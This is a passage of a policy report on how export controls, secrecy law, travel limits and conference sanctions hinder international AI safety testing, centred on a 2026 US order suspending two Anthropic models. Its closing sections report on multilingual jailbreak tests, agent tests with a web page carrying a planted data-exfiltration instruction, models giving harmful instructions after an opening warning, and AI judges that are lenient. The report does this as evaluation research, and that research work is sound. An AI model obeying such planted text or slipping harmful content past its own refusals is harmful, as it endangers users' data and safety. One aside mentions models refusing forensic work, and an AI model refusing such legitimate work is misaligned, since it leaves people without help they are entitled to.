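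Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those Anthropic employs. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to relent. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

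Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This narrowed the licence requirement, though people have described it as a partial licence. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained controlled.

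On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, help develop protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests than before.

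Five senators correctly described "a full lifting of the export controls" on Mythos 5 in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), although S&P Global wrote in mid-July that the agency had "partially reversed" the restriction. But Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and on 30 June Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations. It was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. A foreign partner that wanted Mythos 5 in July no longer needed a licence, but it might still have had to wait for an informal decision that it could not see or appeal.

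### Is using a model an export?

The June order depended on the idea that a person who uses a model receives an export. But users of a closed model never see its weights or source code. Therefore, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to say that the company has "released" its technology. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

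The government could reply that access to a model is equivalent to a release because users can distill the model. It could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such answers, but doubts that this alone could justify a ban on all foreign use.

BIS's past advice also weakens the government's case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

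In November BIS (2026) announced a rule against using foreign data centres to get round its chip controls. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export. The rule does not restrict access to models, but it would probably complicate any plan to give a Chinese company a large computing cluster abroad for safety experiments.

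### Foreign employees and foreign testers

The June order applied equally to British, Canadian and Chinese researchers at Anthropic on work visas, but not to immigrants with permanent residence. Foreign employees regained the legal right to use Mythos 5 after two weeks and Fable 5 after eighteen days. For the four days in between, they could work on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not on Fable 5.

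An order like this can delay repair of the fault that prompted it. Fixing Fable meant training a better filter, and some of the people who know how to do that may be foreigners. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could bar researchers the company needed for the fix, and that in the long run it would make foreign talent very hard to recruit. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised employers to identify which foreign staff could access such models, including through internal tools that send requests automatically. An outside laboratory that used Fable in its experiments would have had to do the same.

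Britain's institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the release, but Lutnick's letter made no exception for allied governments. A foreign institute that wanted to check whether the Amazon technique was dangerous would have needed the American government's permission to use the model. The European Union negotiated for weeks to secure an offer of access to Mythos and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The approved list of 26 June contained only American organisations. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

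### Did the order make anyone safer?

The best argument for the order is the need for speed, because if a model can help people break into computer systems, a government cannot undo the harm after a foreign intelligence service has used it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for stopping the transfer first and judging the technical merits later. A company about to go public also has a financial reason to think its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic itself had held back earlier versions of Mythos because of their hacking ability. The pressure also led Anthropic to tighten its filter and promise the government earlier access to future models.

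Critics reply that nationality is the wrong basis for restricting access to an online service. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that users can hide their location and that nothing stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner. The order stopped law-abiding allied researchers, but anyone already using false accounts would have ignored it.

The evidence on the Amazon technique supports the critics. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the attack code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept from China a capability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic chose and ran these tests and had a lot to gain from the result. But Kessler told Congress that the government relied on its own assessment, and he pointed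 to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, as the office that does such work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

That does not resolve the broader worry about diversion, which the distillation campaigns make more plausible. A successful intelligence service would leave no public trace, and the government may have had secret evidence of a plan to divert the models. If so, outsiders cannot judge the order fairly. Even then, it is hard to see why that evidence would justify locking out a Canadian employee whom Anthropic could identify.

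The senators feared that unpredictable American controls would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order, which shows what investors expected but not whether any customers switched. They also cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model after the OpenAI break-in, but that had more to do with American models refusing to help with forensic work than with export controls.

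### Secret tests

Classification is stricter than export control because it also keeps information from most of a country's own scientists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If a tester without a security clearance gets an accurate weapon design from a chatbot, that design may be classified. The tester would then be unable to lawfully share it with a colleague or find out from the government whether it was correct.

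The United States splits AI testing among agencies, partly by whether the work is classified. In October 2024 President Joe Biden told the AI safety institute to run voluntary, unclassified tests. He gave classified testing of cyberattack abilities to the NSA, and both classified and unclassified nuclear testing to the Energy Department. CAISI, which replaced the institute in 2025, has the job of leading unclassified evaluations. A foreign institute can most easily compare methods with CAISI, whose tests leave out the most sensitive material.

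Anthropic's work on nuclear risk shows how much researchers can share despite secrecy law. Experts from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency began testing its Claude models in 2024. They later gave the company a list of warning signs that distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, kept at a secrecy level that allowed its staff to see it. Anthropic built a filter from the list and reported in August 2025 that it was 96 percent accurate in early tests. Other developers could copy the approach, but outsiders would need the secret knowledge behind the list to check whether it covers the right dangers.

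Britain also publishes scores but withholds the tests. Its AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it would release only some of its results and withhold proprietary material and anything sensitive for national security. That May, it reported how five models had done on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, identifying the models only by colour. A foreign scientist could learn that some models had expert-level knowledge, but could not repeat the test or tell which companies had made those models. A 1958 agreement allows Britain and the United States to exchange information about nuclear weapons, which gives Britain an advantage over most other countries in that area.

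Secrecy also has a scientific benefit, because a high score means little if developers trained the model on the published questions. One compromise is to publish questions about related knowledge that is not itself dangerous. American academics and consultants did this in 2024 with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, removing sensitive information before release. Laboratories anywhere can run it, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help to build a weapon.

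### China's limits

China's commerce ministry lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including some for speech and for recommending content. Many observers linked the change to American pressure on TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. The rules cover transfers through "economic and technical cooperation" as well as sales, so a joint research project could require a licence. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items, including technical data. It applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreigners, which resembles the American deemed-export rule.

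Under China's Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. In March 2024 the internet regulator exempted data produced in academic cooperation, as long as it contained no important data or personal information. Results from a standard test of a chatbot would probably qualify for the exemption. Records of how real people have tried to misuse the chatbot often contain personal information, and a report on an AI agent's attack on a power grid might well count as important data.

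China's state-secrets law is the hardest for a scientist to apply, because its boundaries are vague. It covers secrets in science and technology, and since May 2024 it has also required state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law to documents and data concerning national security and interests. A researcher at a state institute who wants to send unpublished test results to a foreign colleague has to guess how an official would later classify them. The safest choice is to send nothing, which produces no refusal or complaint that anyone could count.

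These laws have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of powerful models. A tester in London may therefore find one of those models easier to examine than Fable, which for a time in June 2026 no foreigner could use without an American licence. The tester would find it much harder to learn what a Chinese state laboratory had discovered about the weapons information that model could provide.

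## What keeps researchers from meeting and working together?

Scientists never write down much of what they know in a document that a government could license or classify. Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully write down and that others learn by working beside them. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No laboratory got the laser working from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

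AI testing also depends on this kind of skill. Suppose an institute tests whether a model can break into a practice computer network. The model works for several hours inside testing software and fails, so a beginner records a failure. An experienced tester reads the log and sees that the model found the weakness, but the testing software cut off its longest command halfway through. The tester fixes the software and reruns the test, and the model gets in. A paper about the test would give the final score and perhaps the code. It probably wouldn't explain how the tester knew to blame the software, and the next model will fail in some other way. A foreign team that has never watched anyone do this could publish a score that is far too low and call a dangerous model safe.

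People can share some of this skill without meeting in person. Two testers on different continents can share a screen, which Collins's laser builders could not do, and software such as Britain's Inspect puts part of the skill into code. But on a scheduled call, people mostly discuss what they already know to ask about.

The same fact worries security services. An official can check a document before it goes abroad, but not what a visitor has learned. The tester in the example also knows how to get better work out of a model, which would help anyone building a commercial or military system. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and co-founded Moonshot AI, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). An American official could argue that his education helped a Chinese competitor more than any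 leaked file did.

### How much Americans and Chinese still work together

Bucknall and colleagues found that China ranked first among foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers. Because the data were incomplete, their count left out 2023 and 2024, when governments began to promote joint safety work. They also counted a paper with Chinese and British co-authors once for each country, so the national shares overlap.

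Newer figures cover AI research in general. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that American-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports that Will Knight of Wired used an AI tool to analyse papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He found that 141 of the 5,290 papers involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Joint work seems to have become a small part of a fast-growing field, but it has not collapsed.

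More Chinese researchers are also building their careers at home. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a research centre, traced 10,280 NeurIPS 2025 authors. Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상* reports their results.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Graduates of Chinese universities working in China | 57% | 69% |
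| Graduates of Chinese universities working in the United States | 32% | 21% |

These figures don't show that Chinese scientists are leaving the United States in large numbers. Ma and Yang compared where people took their first degree with where they work now, so someone who earned an American doctorate and then went home counts as having stayed in China. The number of Chinese graduates in the sample also grew about fourfold, so the 21 percent who worked in the United States in 2025 amount to about 1,250 people, up from about 460 in 2022. Chinese graduates' share of the researchers working in the United States rose by four percentage points, according to InfoCom. The sample covers only about 40 percent of the authors and relies on their online profiles, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* points out.

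Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, also concluded that American strength in AI was lasting and depended on Chinese talent. But The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. If that is roughly right, the United States is keeping the researchers it already has but attracting far fewer new ones.

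### Chinese limits on leaving

China has restricted foreign travel by AI researchers partly through published rules and partly through instructions that outsiders know only from the press.

| Date | Measure | Who it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Warnings against travel to the United States | Leading AI entrepreneurs | Wall Street Journal report, no public order |
| March 2025 | Staff hand over their passports | DeepSeek | Press reports, no public order |
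| May 2026 | Official approval before foreign travel | Founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms | Bloomberg report with anonymous sources |
| 1 July 2026 | Approval for some postings, technical guidance and training abroad | Chinese companies and residents investing abroad | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans linked to breaches of export rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |

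According to The Next Web, officials feared in 2025 that travellers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire valuable intellectual property, and that the United States might detain executives as diplomatic leverage. The last fear has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request.

China has held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state companies for years. Extending this practice to private AI firms is new, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). Employers reportedly justify it by saying that staff might have access to state or commercial secrets. Nusca and The Next Web rely on the same Bloomberg report, and neither could establish which ranks or jobs need approval. The Next Web adds that companies sometimes present the arrangement as their own policy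 and sometimes as government guidance. A foreign host who invites a Chinese researcher may therefore never learn who refused permission for the trip.

The July regulation on investment abroad prohibits investors from transferring restricted technology without approval. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *China’s stricter outbound investment regulations take effect*, sending technical staff, giving guidance and organising training can count as transfer. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Beijing’s power to reverse overseas tech deals unnerves foreign investors* describes a general ban on companies in sensitive industries moving technical staff abroad without approval. The law firm Charltons' summary, *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations*, describes a narrower rule, tied to outbound investment and to technology that China already restricts. On that reading, the rule could cover an Alibaba engineer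 posted to a new company laboratory in London, but probably not a Tsinghua professor spending a term at Oxford, who would still have to consider China's older rules on technology exports.

The September regulation lets the commerce ministry and other authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country for breaking export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Lawyers warn in National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* that the person may get no notice and that the regulation sets no time limit on bans. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* note that officials are not allowed to ban someone merely because of their occupation or employer. That protection matters less if Bloomberg's sources are right, because the approval system they describe applies to people who have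 broken no rule.

Beijing has some reason to worry about losing people. In Ma and Yang's sample, 1,847 graduates of Chinese universities work abroad, while only 118 people with foreign first degrees work in China. Ma doubts that restrictions are the best way to keep talent, and told a Chinese-language newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks". Pay at Chinese AI firms is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, he said, so many researchers may be staying by choice. Safety researchers lose more from the restrictions than product engineers do, because they often travel only to meet foreign colleagues.

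### American limits on arriving

American restrictions mostly affect who can enter the country. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of merging civilian and military technology. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas under it in the first few months. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, promised to revoke Chinese students' visas aggressively, but in August Trump said he would let in 600,000 Chinese students. In September 2026 Ma and Yang still listed tighter visa limits among the reasons more Chinese graduates stay in China. They also listed the growth of China's own AI industry, and their data cannot separate the effects of the two.

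American research-security rules apply to people already in the country. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 requires scientists who seek federal grants to disclose foreign jobs and funding. It also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run programmes covering foreign travel, training and export control. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of certain foreign talent-recruitment schemes from federal research awards. The nuclear weapons laboratories employ many of the people best able to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a bomb. Since April 2025 these laboratories have needed a waiver to admit citizens of China, Russia and a few other countries who are not American permanent residents.

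Investigations have probably discouraged more collaboration than the rules have. The Justice Department ran its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022. Journalists at MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in late 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China, then dropped the case a year later. The News International's *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities* reported in March 2026 that the United States had intensified its investigations of Chinese scientists at American universities, but gave no numbers.

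Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people now worry about whether to give talks at Chinese universities. A professor at a leading public university, who asked not to be named, said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. These are two people's impressions, but they fit the falling share of Chinese graduates in the United States. Ren's example matters for safety work because the exemption for open research would normally cover a talk on published work.

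Restrictions may still be justified for particular people, such as an engineer from a military laboratory who wants to work on model training. But Ma and Yang found that only 34 percent of the sampled researchers working in the United States earned their first degree there. A rule that keeps out most young Chinese scientists would weaken the industry American officials want to protect.

### Four days in March

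On 23 March 2026, the California foundation that runs the NeurIPS conference published a handbook for authors and reviewers of its next meeting. One clause described peer review, editing and publishing as services that American law forbids the foundation to provide to people representing "sanctioned institutions", so it could not accept their papers. A link led to a search tool run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces sanctions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis published that week, preserves the original clause.

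The tool combined lists with very different legal effects. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the strictest, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Another list names companies that Washington associates with the Chinese military, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and only bars Americans from trading in their securities. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* noted that the limits on such companies did not cover academic publishing or conference participation. Read literally, however, the handbook excluded Huawei's researchers because the company was on this second list.

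On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS or reviewing for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On Thursday the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main federation of scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a listed institution, announced she would not review for the conference, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience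 conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

On Friday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped funding travel to the NeurIPS conference. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST also announced that papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. It would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese society had evaluated it. NeurIPS reversed the disputed policy soon afterwards, on the same day, according to Baptista's Reuters report.

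In *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), NeurIPS apologized, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said that the linked tool went well beyond what the law required. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars papers only from parties on the SDN list and anyone the conference "reasonably believes" represents them or is affiliated with them. Global Times counts 873 Chinese entities on that list.

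The dispute continued after the apology. In April, The Wire China reported that CAST had kept its measures and that some Chinese scientists feared that submitting papers could later harm their careers. Chinese scientific bodies had also asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make them more competitive. The conference was due to open in Sydney on 6 December.

### Why institutions go further than the law

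Over-compliance means following a stricter rule than the law requires. A conference that publishes a paper from a sanctioned body risks a legal penalty, but if it rejects a researcher it could lawfully have accepted, most of the harm falls on the researcher. A cautious lawyer will therefore err towards exclusion. NeurIPS described its broad rule as a mistake, and it may well have been one, but a rule that was too lax would have been more likely to alarm its lawyers before it was published.

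The law is unclear enough to make such caution reasonable. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has directly decided whether peer review is a service under the sanctions rules. In 2003 the Treasury ruled that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American engineering society, could not correct the grammar of papers from several embargoed countries. It reversed the ruling in April 2004 with a letter permitting ordinary peer review and copy-editing, according to The Scientist's *US reverses journal embargo*. In 2019 the IEEE restricted Huawei employees from reviewing papers after Washington put the company on an export blacklist, then dropped the restriction once the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

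Government clarifications resolved both of those disputes. But in 2026 NeurIPS changed its own reading of the law, and the Treasury published no new guidance, so another legal team could take the cautious view again.

Chinese bodies could seriously harm NeurIPS by calling a boycott, because the conference needs their scientists. Last year China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there. But if the organisers of a thirty-person AI safety workshop quietly leave a Huawei researcher off the invitation list as a precaution, no federation will call a boycott, and the researcher may never learn why they weren't invited.

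American universities seem to behave similarly. The anonymous professor told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". He is very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues even though his research is public. Over-compliance is hard to measure because it largely involves people not sending invitations or applications.

### What would bring researchers together?

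Holding meetings in neutral countries is the simplest proposal. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he avoids American conferences partly because getting a visa takes so long. He thinks organisers should choose places less likely to exclude people. Researchers would then not need an American visa, but the host country has visa rules too. IJCAI, another large AI conference, met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. Chinese authors submitted more papers than anyone else, but visa problems kept many of them away, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

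Chinese researchers who need exit approval also still need it when a meeting is held in a neutral country. Those who don't get it can lose a publication as well as the trip, because NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to revoke an accepted paper if nobody presents it in person, though an author with a serious reason for not attending may send a substitute. Safety workshops could accept remote presentations, which would protect the publication, but remote presenters would still miss the side conversations.

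Some researchers have suggested moving the NeurIPS Foundation out of the United States, since an American foundation must obey American sanctions even when it holds its conference in Sydney. Moving would free the organisers from some of those rules, but American reviewers and editors would remain subject to them wherever they worked.

Fellowships in third countries could pass on more skill than a conference, because a young researcher would spend a year or two working beside experienced testers in places like Britain or Singapore. Ma and Yang's figures imply that about 600 graduates of Chinese universities already work outside both China and the United States, so these laboratories could draw on people already abroad. A fellowship avoids American visas and most American grant rules, but not American export controls, which still apply to controlled technology in foreign laboratories. Beijing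 might also see the fellowships as a way to recruit Chinese researchers. Singapore has become especially sensitive, because the July rules appear to target Chinese firms that move staff there before seeking foreign investment. Beijing ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company based in Singapore, and barred the company's co-founders from leaving China.

Students would be easier to exchange than senior company staff, who know more secrets and face tighter controls. A fellowship could also require the fellow to return home afterwards. That might reassure Beijing, but it would worry an American official who remembers that Yang Zhilin earned his PhD in the United States, then returned to China and co-founded the AI company Moonshot.

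Secondments, in which one institute lends staff to another, would suit AI safety institutes best. Governments could arrange visas and security checks in advance, and the visitor would learn how the host reads a test log or decides that a model has failed. Secondments work least well between rivals. An American institute is unlikely to let a Chinese official watch tests of an unreleased model, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that even allied researchers can lose access overnight. The United States and China could start with something smaller, such as having their testers spend a week running a published evaluation together on an open-weight model. Neither side would have to share secret test questions or closed weights. Each would still learn something about getting better results from a model, so officials would have to accept a small capability gain.

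An exemption for safety researchers would address their legal fears most directly. Roudi said NeurIPS should at least tell people whether it had asked the Treasury for waivers. A general exemption from visa or export rules would be hard to write, because officials would have to decide who counts as a safety researcher, and people working on more capable models would have a reason to apply. An exemption for specific activities would be easier to enforce. The 2004 letter worked this way, naming peer review and copy-editing without judging the authors.

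The American government could write a similar letter for AI safety, naming activities such as reviewing papers, speaking at open workshops and running published tests on open-weight models. This would reduce over-compliance with little risk to security, because most of these activities are probably lawful already. The letter would not get anyone a visa or change Chinese exit rules. China could issue its own list of safety topics that researchers may discuss abroad without approval, which would give Chinese employers less reason to hold researchers' passports as a precaution.

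## Why do even allied institutes struggle to test models together?

Even close partners such as Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States have trouble studying AI risk together, so rivalry is not the only obstacle. In November 2024 these four joined other governments in a network to jointly test AI models. Its members have since got different scores for the same model on school arithmetic, and in September 2026 the American government asked companies to withhold new models from British testers.

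### Ten members, without China

UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's members in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and American officials describe the network in terms that would make it awkward for China to join. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that one aim of American participation is to "counter authoritarian influence".

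In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its British and American members had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

Britain coordinates the network in 2026 and leads the drafting of its shared guidance, and it has the money to do so. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* puts the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government AI body in the world. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, its first year. This comparison understates American spending because it leaves out classified testing by other agencies. But foreign institutes mostly deal with CAISI, the American institute, which has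 to divide a small staff between them and the American companies.

### Three exercises

Between November 2024 and July 2025, members ran three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test together. They did not set out to decide whether any model was dangerous.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models, some open and some closed |
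| Tasks | Arithmetic, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards against crime, privacy breaches, piracy and jailbreaks, plus hacking | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore and Britain |
| American part | Co-led and ran tests | Advice and analysis on the hacking tests | None listed |

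The American role shrank after the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on the language exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), came out three weeks after Trump returned to office and credits American staff only with help on the hacking tests. Neither the full report on safeguards nor *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the United States as a participant. All nine other members took part in the agent exercise. The change of government may explain the American absence, though a small institute could also have assigned its staff to other work. CAISI stayed in the network and hosted its members in San Diego in December 2025.

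The language exercise showed most clearly what a country testing alone would miss. Staff from the institutes translated or checked over 6,000 prompts, and native speakers judged the models' answers. The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), found that safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, generally within 10 to 15 percent. Protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards, was weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Swahili and some other languages, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, so a tester who read only the first line would have recorded a refusal. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt no, which would be impolite, so software that looks for blunt refusals could miss real ones.

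The network tested models that anyone could download, apart from some closed ones in the agent exercise. The exercises therefore raised few of the security problems that come with testing an unreleased model, but the testers still struggled to get matching results.

### How two honest testers get different scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 on the same set of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 96.4 percent from the American institute, 94.8 percent from the British and 89.9 percent from the Singaporean.

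For every 1,000 questions, the American testers recorded 36 wrong answers and the Singaporean testers 101. The three teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found differences in how much the model could write before the software cut it off and in how the software picked out the final answer. Suppose a model reasons for several lines and ends with "so the total is $1,250". If the software cuts it off a line early, there is no answer to mark, and if the software takes the first whole number it finds, it may read "1" and mark a correct answer wrong.

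After Singapore fixed its settings, its score rose to 96.2 percent, or 38 wrong answers per 1,000. So 63 of the original 101 errors came from the testing set-up, not the model's arithmetic. The mistake made the model look weaker than it was. In a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The three teams could also disagree without anyone making a mistake. They ran SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text cannot answer, to see whether the model would invent answers. They scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missed answers.

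| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Detailed, tuned to this test, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | None | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The American and British scores differ by 9.4 points, while each team's margin of error is under half a point. More questions would shrink those margins but would not close the gap, because the two teams were measuring different things. The Americans came closer to measuring what the model can do for someone who works to get the most out of it, and the British closer to what it does with a plain request. For a dangerous ability, the American approach is usually the better guide, since a determined attacker will make that effort too. But it has no obvious stopping point, because another week of tuning might have added two more points, and an institute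 with more staff can more easily spend that week. Any government that wants to tie a rule to a score would have to specify how hard the testers must try.

Testers can also disagree because the model has changed under the same name. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts in a UK AISI test. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts the following month (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Two institutes that each tested "Mythos Preview" that spring could therefore have correctly reported very different success rates.

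### When an AI marks the answers

Testers often have a second AI model mark the answers, because reading thousands of them by hand takes too long. This was hardest in the agent exercise, where testers gave two AI agents tasks with simulated tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but hid a trap, such as a web page with a planted instruction to send away the user's data. An agent passed if it refused the crime, ignored the planted instruction or asked before doing something risky.

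Neither agent did well. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give these pass rates, as judged by people:

| Agent | Lowest language | Highest language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, larger and closed | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| Model B, smaller and open | 14% | 35% | 23% |

English scored slightly higher overall, at about 40 percent, but only because of Model A. Model B was no safer in English than in other languages. Each agent had only 156 tasks per language, so a score of 40 percent has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, and many of the differences between languages are too small to mean much.

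The pass rate also mixes safety with skill. On some of the harmless tasks, an agent failed if it could not use the tools, and about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English ended this way. An unskilled agent may therefore look unsafe, and nobody knows how it would behave once it became competent.

The AI judges added more uncertainty. One disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually more lenient than the human markers, though in Mandarin they were stricter. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the human markers recognised this as a crime while the judges classed it as harmless. When an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human markers failed it because it had partly complied, but some judges passed it.

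If people pass an agent on 46 percent of tasks and a judge disagrees with them on 23 percent, the judge's pass rate could be as high as 69 percent. That would require the judge to be more lenient in every disagreement. The real error would be smaller, since some disagreements cancel out, but an institute that relied on the judge alone would not know how much smaller.

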